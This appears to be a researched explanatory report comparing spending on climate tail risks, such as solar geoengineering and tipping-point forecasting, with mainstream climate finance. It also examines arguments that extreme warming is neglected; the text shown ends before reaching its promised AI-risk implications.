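# Spending on climate tail risks compared with mainstream climate finance, and what the comparison implies for AI risk

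## What climate tail risks are and what it means to neglect them

In 2024 the world invested just over 2 trillion dollars in cutting greenhouse gas emissions and adapting to climate change, according to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Climate Policy Initiative, a research and advisory organisation. That is roughly 45,000 times the funding for solar geoengineering, a proposed way of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, which received about 44 million dollars a year between 2021 and 2025, according to SRM360's analysis of grants and investments, *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* Research on other aspects of a climate catastrophe, such as very high warming or the loss of an ice sheet, also receives little funding compared with the total. People disagree about whether this is a mistake, and their disagreement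 is relevant to artificial intelligence, where a heavily funded industry also contains a small field working on catastrophic risk.

### Mitigation, adaptation and climate finance

In the glossary to its latest synthesis report, *Annex I* (2023), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, defines mitigation as human intervention to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or enhance the sinks that remove these gases from the air. Building a wind farm and planting a forest are both mitigation. Adaptation is adjustment to the current or expected climate, such as building a higher sea wall or growing a drought-tolerant crop.

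Climate finance funds mitigation and adaptation, but the IPCC notes that the term has no agreed definition, so every total depends on what is counted. Abraham and colleagues count new investment that directly or indirectly benefits mitigation or adaptation, as well as spending on policy support and training. They exclude the resale of existing assets, which funds nothing new, and guarantees and insurance, which may never pay out. A household's purchase of an electric car or a heat pump counts towards the total. About 95 per cent of the 2024 figure went to mitigation. Much of it, then, was spent on useful equipment that also happens to emit less, rather than set aside to address climate risk.

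### Three sources of uncertainty

How bad climate change becomes depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how strongly the climate responds, and how much damage a given amount of warming does. Nobody knows any of the three in advance.

Emissions, and therefore warming, depend on technology and on the policies people choose. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming in 2100 of 2.7 °C above the pre-industrial level if governments keep to current policies, 2.1 °C if they also meet their formal pledges and binding long-term targets, and 1.9 °C if they carry out everything they have announced. The UN Environment Programme's estimates are similar, at 2.8 °C on current policies and 2.1 °C with every pledge and net-zero target met, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

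The same path of emissions could lead to different temperatures because scientists are uncertain how strongly the climate will respond. On the most ambitious path that the UN programme assessed, there is a 66 per cent chance that warming will stay within a peak of 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century, and about an even chance that it will return to 1.5 °C by 2100. Scientists summarise the climate's response in a single number called climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

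Feedbacks make this number hard to pin down. Snow and ice reflect up to 80 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, against about 30 per cent for the Earth as a whole, in the figures of *IPCC vocabulary* (2023), a plain-language glossary. When ice melts, darker ground or water absorbs more sunlight, which causes more warming, which melts more ice. Suppose that a doubling of carbon dioxide would on its own warm the planet by 1.2 °C, and that every degree of warming brings a further *f* degrees through feedbacks of this kind. Those *f* degrees bring another *f*² degrees, and so on, so the eventual warming is

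1.2 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + …) = 1.2 ÷ (1 − *f*).

If *f* is 0.6, the warming is 3 °C. If that estimate of *f* is off by 0.2, the warming could be 2 °C (*f* = 0.4), which is one degree lower, or 6 °C (*f* = 0.8), which is three degrees higher. The same size of error in the feedbacks therefore changes the temperature more on the hot side than on the cool side.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, described the same asymmetry in a review of extreme climate risks that it drafted in 2013. It added that the oceans take up heat slowly, so if climate sensitivity is very high, the full warming will probably take centuries to arrive. A long upper tail in sensitivity therefore matters mainly for the distant future, and less for the temperature in 2100.

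The harm from warming is uncertain too, because the same physical change can be a nuisance or a disaster depending on how people respond. Open Philanthropy cited projections that if the sea rose more than two metres this century, which it described as unlikely, about 300,000 people would lose their homes if coastal communities adapted and nearly 200 million if they did not. Economists often assume that damage grows with the square of warming. The review called this assumption common but not necessarily well grounded, and used it to calculate that a 10 per cent risk of 6.4 °C is about as harmful as a certain 2 °C, since 0.1 × 6.4² is 4.1 and 2² is 4. The 10 per cent came from a 2007 IPCC assessment and a path of high emissions. It is no longer a fair probability, but the arithmetic does not depend on that. If damage grew with the cube of warming instead, the same 10 per cent risk would be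 more than three times as bad as a certain 2 °C, and according to the review, damage at high temperatures might well grow faster than the square.

### Tails, fat tails and tipping points

The tail of a risk is the unlikely, very harmful end of the range of possible outcomes. How much it matters depends on how fast the probabilities shrink as the outcomes get worse. Two hypothetical forecasts might each give a 10 per cent chance that warming exceeds 4 °C. The first is a bell curve centred on 3 °C, which has a thin tail. The second has a fat tail, because beyond 4 °C the chance of exceeding a given temperature falls by only a factor of eight each time that temperature doubles.

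| Chance that warming exceeds | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 10% | 10% |
| 6 °C | about 1 in 17,000 | about 1 in 34 |
| 8 °C | less than 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 80 |

The two forecasts look equally worrying in the first row, but they differ in expected harm, which is the sum over all outcomes of probability times harm. Under the thin-tailed forecast, temperatures above 6 °C add almost nothing to expected harm unless the harm there is astronomically large. Under the fat-tailed forecast, if harm grows with the cube of warming, the band from 4 to 8 °C adds exactly as much as the band from 8 to 16 °C, and every further doubling adds the same amount again, so the sum has no limit. The infinite total is an artefact of the formula, since no planet warms without limit. But it explains how two analysts who agree about the likely outcomes can disagree widely about the expected harm,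 because their estimates depend heavily on where each of them cuts off the tail.

In practice, nobody can simply look up these probabilities. The IPCC's definition of "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" includes events whose probability is "not well known" as well as those whose probability is low. Many of the worst climate outcomes fall at least partly into the "not well known" category.

The main examples are tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a self-reinforcing and often irreversible way. The Greenland ice sheet may have one. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster, and past some point the loss would continue even if global warming stopped. The North Atlantic subpolar gyre, a large rotating current south of Greenland, may also have one. In winter its salty surface water cools, grows dense and sinks, which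 helps draw in more salty water from the south. Fresh meltwater makes the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. This draws in less salt from the south, and the surface becomes fresher still. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is paying for an early warning system for the gyre through its programme *Forecasting Tipping Points*, partly because the gyre could cross its threshold within decades.

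An ice sheet or an ocean current could collapse even if warming by the end of the century only reaches the central forecast. According to the Mail & Guardian, the Environment Programme warned that every further fraction of a degree and every year spent above 1.5 °C raises the risk of irreversible damage to both. Tail research therefore has to cover tipping points as well as the high end of the temperature forecasts. It also includes work on what either kind of event would do to societies and on emergency responses.

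### Solar geoengineering and carbon removal

Solar geoengineering, often abbreviated to SRM, is the most debated emergency response. One method would spread fine particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, to reflect a little sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. Another method would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to brighten them. Poulin, in *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback*, describes an Australian project that since 2016 has sprayed salt water from a barge over the Great Barrier Reef to shade the corals and cool the water around them.

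Reflecting sunlight counteracts the effect of carbon dioxide without removing it, and the two effects do not cancel everywhere. In the computer experiments that Poulin summarises, geoengineering could hold temperatures at their present level while carbon dioxide kept rising, but average global rainfall would fall. Particles also drop out of the stratosphere within a few years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped, the masked warming would return. Because of these drawbacks, geoengineering is treated as a response to the worst cases. Open Philanthropy observed that its risks might seem worth taking only when the alternative is extreme.

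Carbon removal differs from solar geoengineering, although people sometimes call both "geoengineering". It takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it durably in forests, rock or the sea, so it acts on the cause of the warming. Returning to 1.5 °C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, according to a UN estimate reported in the Mail & Guardian. That is eight years of the world's emissions at the 2024 rate. Under the IPCC's definition, removal is mitigation because it enhances a sink, whereas the same glossary describes solar geoengineering as unrelated to greenhouse gas mitigation. The UN's most ambitious path, as described in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), also combines steep emission cuts with a growing volume of removals. In this comparison, money for carbon removal therefore counts as mainstream climate finance, and money for solar geoengineering counts as spending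 on tail risks.

### What "neglected" can mean

Calling the worst cases neglected may mean that work on them has a small budget, that it gets a small share of a larger total, or that the next dollar spent on it would do more good than a dollar spent elsewhere. Only the last meaning, neglect at the margin, is a reason to move money.

A field's share of spending, unlike its budget, depends on the total it is compared with. Solar geoengineering receives 44 million dollars a year, which is 0.002 per cent of world investment in clean energy, according to SRM360, but about 0.3 per cent of the 15 billion dollars that philanthropists gave to climate mitigation in 2024. The second share is more than a hundred times the first.

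The two numbers also don't measure what another dollar would achieve. Imagine a town that spends 100 million dollars a year on flood walls and 100,000 dollars on inspecting an old dam upstream. It could spend another 100,000 dollars on more wall, which would prevent 300,000 dollars of expected damage, or on a second inspection. If the inspectors have seen only half of the dam, a second inspection might have a one in ten chance of finding a fault whose repair would save the town 20 million dollars. That inspection is worth 2 million dollars, nearly seven times as much as the wall. If they have already checked the whole dam with good instruments, the chance might be only one in a thousand. The inspection is then worth 20,000 dollars, and the town should build more wall. The inspection budget is equally small in both cases, in dollars and as a share, but the value of adding to it depends on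 how much remains to be found and whether anyone can act on it.

A huge budget may also be too small. Abraham and colleagues' lowest estimate of the investment the world needs by 2035 is 6.2 trillion dollars a year, about three times the present flow. If that is right, a further dollar of ordinary mitigation may still achieve a good deal, and tail research has to beat that return to be a better use of the money.

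People hold four main views on the gap between the two budgets. Some think the worst cases are neglected at the margin, because they account for much of the expected harm and receive very little of the money. Others think scientists already study the worst cases enough that more funding would add little to what decision-makers know. A third group counts spending on ordinary emission cuts as spending on the worst cases, since cuts lower the risk of extreme warming by proportionately more than they lower the central forecast. Finally, critics of geoengineering want research on it to stay small or stop, mainly because they fear that the prospect of a technical rescue would weaken the effort to cut emissions.

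## What is spent on climate change and on its worst cases

### Where two trillion dollars comes from and what it buys

Climate finance doubled from 1.0 trillion dollars in 2019 to 2.0 trillion in 2024, by Abraham and colleagues' count. Growth slowed to 6 per cent in 2024, and preliminary figures put it at about 2.5 per cent in 2025, for a total of 2.06 trillion. Of the 2024 total, 1,907 billion dollars went to mitigation and 64 billion to adaptation. Another 36 billion went to projects that do both, such as restoring mangroves, which take up carbon and protect the coast from floods.

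A little over 60 per cent of climate finance was private. Banks and other commercial financial institutions put in 572 billion dollars, households 333 billion and companies 327 billion. Governments paid 140 billion directly. Development banks, state-owned banks and state-owned firms supplied another 609 billion, and China accounted for 72 per cent of what the state-owned banks and firms invested. About 85 per cent of all the money was spent in the country it came from.

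Most of these payers expect a financial return or a product for their money. Grants came to 134 billion dollars, about 7 per cent of the total, and nearly all the rest was loans, equity and household purchases. Energy, transport and buildings received 90 per cent of the money. Battery-electric vehicles made up almost four fifths of transport spending. Households spent 111 billion dollars on them and 87 billion on small solar installations. The breakdown has no separate sector for research.

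The total depends on debatable choices about what to count. Abraham and colleagues leave out nuclear power and fossil fuels. They also leave out nearly all electricity grids, because it is often hard to tell whether a particular power line serves renewable energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA) includes nuclear power and grids, and the grids alone add $388 billion. For efficient vehicles, the IEA counts only the extra cost over an ordinary vehicle, while Abraham and colleagues count the full price and also include railways and other public transport. Their transport figure is therefore $492 billion, compared with the IEA's $312 billion. The two totals for 2024 are almost identical, at $2,008 billion for Abraham and colleagues and $2,031 billion for the IEA excluding fossil fuels, partly because these differences happen to offset each other. Abraham and colleagues also have provisional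 estimates for metro lines, more of the grid and households' own adaptation, which would raise their total to about $2.25 trillion. The IEA puts investment in fossil fuels that year at $1.2 trillion.

Adaptation gets little of this money. The UN Environment Programme's *Adaptation Gap Report 2026* estimates that developing countries need about 305 billion dollars a year to adapt, or 420 billion by 2035 after inflation, as summarised in Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered*. The estimate draws on countries' own plans and modelling, and leaves out most of what the private sector would have to spend, which could be another 260 billion a year in the 2030s. Developed countries provided between 28.2 and 31.7 billion dollars of public money for adaptation in 2024, only 1 billion more than the year before, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling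 far short of what countries need* (2026). Loans made up 55 per cent of the finance, and about half of the lending was on commercial terms.

Some investments that funders label as adaptation do little to help anyone adapt. Down To Earth reports that the Environment Programme examined 111 investments by 13 funds and facilities and found a strong adaptation rationale in only 15. Another 75 treated resilience as a secondary benefit, and 21 had no direct adaptation focus.

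The adaptation figures are also inconsistent. The Environment Programme estimates that developing countries spend 50 billion dollars a year of their own public money on adaptation. Adding the foreign money brings the total for developing countries alone to at least 78 billion, more than the 64 billion Abraham and colleagues report for the whole world. They acknowledge that their count omits much domestic government spending because the data are poor, and some of the missing money may be counted in their category for projects that serve both adaptation and mitigation. The true total for adaptation could easily be 50% higher than theirs.

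Philanthropists gave 15 billion dollars to mitigation in 2024, according to figures that SRM360 takes from ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks such giving. This is less than 1 per cent of climate finance, but philanthropists have been the largest funders of solar geoengineering.

### Solar geoengineering

SRM360 has traced 267 million dollars of funding for solar geoengineering from 2007 to the end of 2025. About 80 per cent of it, 214 million, arrived from 2021 to 2025. In 2025 prices, that is 221 million dollars, or an average of 44 million a year. Funders have publicly committed another 154 million from 2026 onwards. If they spend all of it by the end of 2030, that is about 31 million a year, so maintaining the recent rate would require new grants.

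Philanthropists provided 102 million of the 267 million dollars, governments 87.5 million and commercial investors 77.5 million. Nearly all the commercial money went to Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli firm developing reflective particles for the stratosphere, whose commercial motive many in the field dispute. It raised 15 million dollars in 2023 and 60 million in 2025. Research, mostly at universities, received 51 per cent of the total, and non-profit groups engaged in public awareness and advocacy received 21 per cent, so the 44 million dollars a year covers more than research. Without Stardust, the average for the last five years falls to about 29 million, which still includes some advocacy.

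A handful of funders dominate. The table adds what each has spent to what it has committed, in SRM360's figures.

| Funder | Spent and committed, million dollars |
|---|---|
| Stardust's investors | 75.0 |
| UK government | 64.2 |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | 50.0 |
| Simons Foundation | 50.0 |
| US government | 26.5 |
| Australian government | 22.6 |
| Coefficient Giving | 16.7 |
| LAD Climate Fund | 10.1 |
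| German government | 10.1 |
| Bill Gates | 9.7 |

The first four account for 57 per cent of everything spent or committed. The UK accounts for 94 per cent of the government money committed from 2026 onwards. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* reports that the US government has committed less than 400,000 dollars for the coming years and that Australia's programme to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef has no new support.

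Most of the British money comes from ARIA, the agency that also funds the early warning system for the subpolar gyre. Its Exploring Climate Cooling programme has a budget of 56.8 million pounds (77.2 million dollars), spread over several years and 22 projects. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin 2026) describes several of them. The University of Cambridge is receiving 5.5 million pounds to study new kinds of particle through laboratory work, models and flights that release nothing into the stratosphere. Cornell University has half a million pounds to work out how large an outdoor test would have to be to reduce the uncertainty usefully. The University of the Philippines Los Baños has 150,000 pounds to study public opinion and ethics. The programme will also support five small outdoor experiments, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing by POST,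 the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

A second British funder, the Natural Environment Research Council, put 10 million pounds into four geoengineering projects in April 2025 (Clark 2025, *Geoengineering*, a minister's written answer to Parliament). The two programmes' combined budget is larger than the 64.2 million dollars in the table because ARIA has yet to allocate some of its money and SRM360 leaves out projects on related ideas such as thickening sea ice.

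The European Union may soon become a large funder too, though for work on detecting solar geoengineering. Mathur (2026) reports in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* that the EU has opened a tender worth 35 million euros, or 39.4 million dollars. The winning researchers would study how a government could notice that someone was cooling the planet, identify who was doing it and assess the effects on climate and ecosystems. The EU Council called in April for a moratorium on deploying the technology. The tender has not yet been awarded, but it is far larger than the 2.3 million dollars that SRM360 lists as committed by the EU. If the EU awards it in full, known commitments worldwide will rise by about a quarter.

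Newer philanthropic ventures are small but growing quickly. According to SRM360, Reflective, a Californian non-profit that wants to speed up research on stratospheric particles, had 1.8 million dollars in 2024, 4.0 million in 2025 and 7.6 million in 2026. The Degrees Initiative, a British charity, has spent or committed 8.2 million dollars to support researchers in 27 developing countries. This is unusual, because countries in the Global North supply more than 99 per cent of the field's money and receive 97 per cent of it.

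### Why the counts disagree

Other organisations' totals range from less than half of SRM360's figure to 25% above it. The totals cover different years, but that explains only part of the difference.

POST estimates global research funding at around 340 million dollars between 2007 and 2025, but gives no source or method. The German Environment Agency's *The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)* lists 59 projects that started between 2007 and August 2024, with contributions totalling about 164 million euros. Sanborn and Sapinski found just over 128 million dollars in funding from 2020 to 2025 in *Who Funds and Who Pays*, a study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation that wants geoengineering funding to end. An older estimate from Harvard's Salata Institute (2024) is about 95 million dollars for 2008 to 2021, or 7 million a year.

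| Count | Period | Total | How it treats awards that run for several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRM360 | 2007–2025 | 267 million dollars | Leaves money due after 2025 in a separate total |
| POST | 2007–2025 | About 340 million dollars | Not stated |
| German Environment Agency | 2007–September 2024 | About 164 million euros | Books the whole award in the year the project starts |
| Sanborn and Sapinski | January 2020–September 2025 | Over 128 million dollars | Books ARIA's programme almost entirely in 2025 |
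| Salata Institute | 2008–2021 | About 95 million dollars | Not stated |

The last column probably explains most of the gap between SRM360 and POST. In 2024 the Simons Foundation promised up to 10 million dollars a year until 2029. The German Environment Agency counts the whole promise as 2024 funding, while SRM360 assigns 29.4 million dollars from the foundation and 49.3 million from the British government to 2026 or later. Adding both amounts to SRM360's 267 million gives 346 million, close to POST's figure.

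A second calculation also suggests that POST's total counts money promised rather than money spent. Chalmin extended the German series by adding about 127 million euros of awards made in 2025, each counted in full. This brings the series to 291 million euros, or between 330 and 345 million dollars depending on the exchange rate. Some doubt remains because POST attributes about 170 million dollars to public sources, while both calculations put the public share nearer 140 million.

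Sanborn and Sapinski's figure of 128 million dollars is lower because it includes only the payments whose amounts they know, which are 35 of the 78 research grants and 29 of the 107 other payments they identified. They used only public information, mostly in English, and stopped collecting data in September 2025, a month before Stardust announced its 60 million dollars. They think the real amount is at least three to four times higher, which would mean roughly 380 to 510 million dollars.

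That range is about twice what SRM360 found over nearly the same years. SRM360 asked organisations directly, so it could fill in many values that public records lack. The missing payments may also be smaller than average, since large awards are usually announced, and in that case extrapolating from the known ones would overestimate the total. But SRM360's figure is probably too low. SRM360 calls its total conservative in its *SRM Funding Tracker*, and it counts payments of unknown size as zero. China has reported only 1.8 million dollars, and little is known about what else it may be funding.

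Sanborn and Sapinski also criticise SRM360 for counting whole grants when only part of the money pays for geoengineering. SRM360 says that when an organisation works on several things, it looks for the part that concerns geoengineering or asks the organisation to state the fraction, and that it leaves out organisations for which geoengineering is a minor activity. It also says it removes money that one non-profit passes on to another, to avoid counting it twice. However, nobody outside can check the fractions that organisations report. SRM360 is also not a disinterested party, because leaders of both Reflective and the Degrees Initiative sit on its board.

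SRM360's count is still the best match for climate finance because both are annual flows, although Abraham and colleagues record financial commitments rather than payments. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the broad comparison. Even at the top of Sanborn and Sapinski's range, geoengineering would have received about 85 million dollars a year, or 0.004 per cent of world investment in clean energy.

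### Tipping points, extreme warming and collapse

Geoengineering is the only part of tail research with several competing estimates of spending. For tipping points, the largest single budget is that of ARIA's Forecasting Tipping Points programme. ARIA says it launched the programme in 2025 with £81 million, has since raised the budget to £114 million, and aims to have a first working version of the early warning system by 2030. The larger budget is about $155 million at the exchange rate SRM360 uses for the agency's other programme, as much as all known commitments to geoengineering from 2026 onwards.

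The money pays for cheap sensors in the North Atlantic, models that combine their readings with physics and machine learning, and work with the people who would have to act on a warning. A second round of applications closes in December 2026. If the agency spends the budget evenly over five years, it will spend about 31 million dollars a year, slightly more than the world has recently spent on geoengineering outside Stardust. The agency's two climate programmes together have a budget of about 170 million pounds, so a change in this one British funder's priorities would alter the size of the field.

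Money for the same questions also goes through ClimTip, a European Union research project on tipping points, and the Arête Glacier Initiative, a non-profit that funds research on glaciers and sea-level rise. According to SRM360, the Arctic Stabilization Initiative, launched in 2025, has raised 9 million dollars and wants 60 million for research on thinning the clouds that trap heat over the Arctic. The University of Chicago's Climate Systems Engineering initiative had 2.5 million dollars in 2025 and expects 14.6 million over the following three years. Its researchers study solar geoengineering, carbon removal and ways to slow the loss of glaciers, but the total does not show how much goes to the glacier work.

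There seems to be no tally of spending on extreme warming and societal collapse. One reason is that the work is hard to separate from ordinary climate science. A modeller who simulates this century under high emissions learns something about extreme warming even if the grant was for a study of rainfall. Ocean sensors and ice-sheet models are used for everyday forecasts as well as for studying worst cases. Research on famine or state failure might be funded from an agriculture or security budget and not mention climate in its title.

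The Degrees Initiative's grants show how far the categories overlap. By October 2025 its researchers had published 51 modelling studies that used the IPCC's emissions scenarios, and Chalmin reports that 37 of them used one of the two highest-emission scenarios. None used a low one. Chalmin, who writes for a group that opposes geoengineering, objects that a very hot baseline makes the technology look more useful than it would be in a likelier future. The choice of scenarios also means that money booked as geoengineering research paid for simulations of a very hot world, including studies of malaria, cocoa and the West African monsoon. But these studies estimate how far geoengineering would change the outcome, so they are a poor substitute for research on how societies would cope without it.

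Spending on geoengineering and ARIA's tipping point programme comes to about 75 million dollars a year. Even if all the untracked work on tipping points, extreme warming and collapse cost ten times as much, tail research would still receive only about 825 million dollars a year, or 0.04 per cent of climate finance. The missing figures matter much more for how climate scientists divide their own effort, because 825 million dollars would be a large part of any research budget and 75 million might be a small one.

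### What to divide by

The shares in the table below all use the same figure for geoengineering, 44 million dollars a year. The comparisons with clean energy and philanthropy come from SRM360, and the figure for grants comes from Abraham and colleagues. Public climate research has no current world total as well established as these figures, and the Salata Institute says only that geoengineering has received a tiny fraction of spending on climate research. The last row, which covers public climate research, therefore uses an assumed range, only to show the order of magnitude.

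| Compared with | Size, dollars a year | Geoengineering as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World investment in clean energy, 2025 | Just over 2 trillion | 0.002% |
| Grants within climate finance, 2024 | 134 billion | 0.03% |
| Philanthropy for climate mitigation, 2024 | About 15 billion | 0.3% |
| Public climate research | 2 to 10 billion (assumed) | 0.4% to 2% |

The first row compares money for research and advocacy with purchases of cars and solar farms. When a utility spends 1 billion dollars on a solar farm, the whole billion counts as clean energy investment, but the utility expects to recover it from customers over the following decades. A foundation that gives a laboratory 1 million dollars to study reflective particles does not get the money back. People who choose a clean option give up only its extra cost for the sake of the climate. If an electric car costs 40,000 dollars and a similar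 petrol car costs 35,000, the buyer gives up 5,000 dollars, but Abraham and colleagues would record 40,000. Most new large solar and wind plants may require no sacrifice, since they now produce electricity more cheaply than new fossil-fuel plants.

The first share can also change when funding for geoengineering research stays the same. Electricity from large solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2024 than in 2010. If all clean equipment halved in price and the world bought the same amount of it, investment would fall to about 1 trillion dollars and geoengineering's share would double. A boom in electric car sales would raise investment and lower the share, making tail research look more neglected.

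Even a research field with all the money it can use will spend far less than an industry. Replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and boilers costs trillions because there are so many of them, whereas a climate model costs the same to run however many people read the results. If geoengineering research received 1 billion dollars a year, more than twenty times its present funding, that would still be only 0.05 per cent of clean energy investment.

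Comparing geoengineering with grants or philanthropy avoids some of these problems, because that money could in principle have gone to tail research, unlike what a family spends on a car. The comparison with philanthropy is still uneven, because the 44 million dollars includes money from governments and Stardust's investors. Philanthropists supplied 38 per cent of the total from 2007 to 2025. If that proportion held over the last five years, they gave about 17 million dollars a year to geoengineering, which is closer to 0.1 than to 0.3 per cent of what they gave to mitigation.

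The same correction applies to public research. Governments supplied about a third of the money, or 14 to 15 million dollars a year on the same assumption. That would be 0.15 to 0.7 per cent of the assumed climate research budget, a share roughly 70 to 350 times as large as geoengineering's share of clean energy investment.

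## The view that the worst cases are neglected

People who think the worst cases are neglected at the margin argue that harm rises faster than temperature, that high warming is not very improbable, and that researchers give it less attention than its probability warrants. They conclude that effort should shift towards it. The fullest statement of this case is *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an article by eleven researchers in fields that include Earth science, public health and anthropology. The article defines extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100.

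### Harm rises faster than temperature

Kemp and colleagues use maize as an example. In any one year, the chance that the main maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their output is 7 per cent at 2 °C of warming and 86 per cent at 4 °C. Doubling the warming therefore makes such a loss about twelve times as likely. The risk rises faster than the average harvest shrinks, because a steady fall in yields can turn a rare bad year into a normal one. Food systems are built around normal years, so the frequency of bad ones matters a good deal.

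Ice sheets also have thresholds. In one modelling study, the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to shrink irreversibly at about 2 °C of warming. Much of the far larger East Antarctic sheet would follow at 6 to 9 °C, slowly raising the sea by more than 40 metres.

The largest harms in their account come from one failure causing another. For example, a cyclone could knock out a region's electricity, and a heatwave could then kill people who would otherwise have had cooling. On a larger scale, a failed harvest might lead governments to ban food exports, which would raise prices and unsettle countries that depend on imports. In a medium-high scenario for emissions and population, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in already fragile states. Climate change could also make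 it harder to recover from other disasters, such as a nuclear war.

The evidence is much better for the direct effects of climate change than for how those effects could lead to collapse. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, but they do not estimate how likely climate change is to cause one. They describe the relationship between climate change and conflict as complicated, and they warn against drawing simple lessons from ancient societies that collapsed when the climate shifted. They see this ignorance as a reason to do the research.

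### High warming is not very improbable

In 2022 Kemp and colleagues wrote that the world was heading for between 2.1 and 3.9 °C of warming by 2100, so their threshold of 3 °C lay in the middle of the range. The argument for higher temperatures depends on climate sensitivity. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman estimated in *Climate Shock* (2015) that if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, warming would have about a 10 per cent chance of eventually exceeding 6 °C.

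That estimate depends on climate sensitivity, the warming caused by each doubling of carbon dioxide, which is roughly constant. The pre-industrial concentration was about 280 parts per million, so 700 is 2.5 times as much, or 1.32 doublings. Warming then passes 6 °C if sensitivity is above 6 ÷ 1.32, or about 4.5 °C. Kemp and colleagues, citing the IPCC's 2021 assessment, put the chance of a sensitivity that high at 18 per cent. This looks high beside the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, which has at least a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, and newer estimates generally give a lower chance of very high sensitivity.

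Wagner and Weitzman's 10 per cent chance of 6 °C also assumes that the concentration reaches 700 parts per million. If the chance of that were one in five, the chance of reaching 6 °C this way would be only 2 per cent, and the full warming might take centuries.

Kemp and colleagues argue that low emissions reduce the danger but don't remove it, because natural systems could also add greenhouse gases. Thawing permafrost releases carbon dioxide and methane, and drought and fire release carbon from the Amazon. They also cite simulations in which the low clouds that shade much of the ocean break up, adding about 8 °C of warming, at carbon dioxide levels the world could approach by 2100. They call effects of this kind largely speculative.

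They also think that catastrophe could happen at modest warming. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, an answer to critics, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer independently has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The calculation shows how small risks add up, but the 99 per cent is an assumption. With 99.9 per cent for each layer, the chance of disaster would be 0.5 per cent.

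### Researchers give high warming too little attention

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) used IPCC reports, which summarise the published research on climate change, to measure what researchers pay attention to. The study counted every temperature written as a number followed by "°C" in six reports: the three main volumes of the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, and the special reports on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and frozen regions. It then compared each temperature's share of the mentions with the probability Wagner and Weitzman gave it at carbon dioxide concentrations of 550 and 700 parts per million.

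| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C and above | About two thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C and above | 10% | Under 1% |

Warming of 3 °C was the most likely outcome at 700 parts per million but accounted for less than 3 per cent of mentions. More than half were of 1.5 °C. Some of these came from the special report on that temperature, which governments had requested. When Jehn and colleagues left that report out, 1.5 °C still had a much larger share of mentions than its probability would justify.

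Many mentions of high temperatures had nothing to do with future warming. Jehn and colleagues checked those between 5 and 10 °C and found that the share referring to a change in global average temperature ranged from 57 per cent at 7 °C to none at 10 °C. Even the mentions that did refer to such a change were mostly about the warming since the last ice age or possible values of climate sensitivity. The fifth assessment's volume on impacts mentioned 8 °C three times, once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the temperature that suits salmon.

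They acknowledge limits to their method. The number of mentions does not match the number of studies, and it is a poor measure of how thorough those studies are. The topics of special reports reflect political requests as well as scientific need. They also relied on one set of probabilities from 2015. A search of two databases of academic papers showed a similar pattern, but so many results were irrelevant that they could not give firm numbers. They describe their finding as a starting point for discussion.

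The choice of concentration matters more than Jehn and colleagues suggest. They call the gap between attention and probability relatively insensitive to it and report that the gap is still large at 600 parts per million. But at 550, the level they expected from the policies governments had already announced, attention and probability roughly match once the special report on 1.5 °C is left out. The large gap in the table therefore describes a world with considerably higher emissions than those policies implied. In their defence, there is a case for including the special report, because it is evidence of what governments and scientists chose to examine. Jehn and colleagues ask why the IPCC wrote one about 1.5 °C and none about 3 °C or more, which they thought both more likely and more harmful.

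A count of this kind also includes sentences that report no research. Each mention of the goal of keeping warming "well below 2 °C" adds one to the total for 2 °C. The count can also miss relevant research, since a study of crop failure in a very hot world may name its scenario without giving a temperature.

It is also unclear whether attention should be proportional to probability. If harm rises with the square of warming, 6 °C is four times as bad as 3 °C and should be mentioned more often than its probability alone would justify. But governments may have good reason to ask more about 1.5 and 2 °C, because those are their targets.

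*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) extended the count back to the IPCC's first assessment in 1990. In the first four assessments, mentions were split about equally between temperatures above and below 2 °C. The share above 2 °C fell in the fifth assessment and was only 14 per cent in the sixth.

That leaves 86 per cent at 2 °C or below. A press release from Justus Liebig University Giessen (2022), where the lead author worked, gives slightly different figures, with 60 per cent of mentions below 2 °C in the fifth assessment and 80 per cent in the sixth. If 80 per cent were below 2 °C and 14 per cent above, only 6 per cent would be left for 2 °C itself, which seems too few for one of the two Paris targets. The press release probably used rounded figures or included 2 °C in the lower group. Both sets of figures show a large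 shift.

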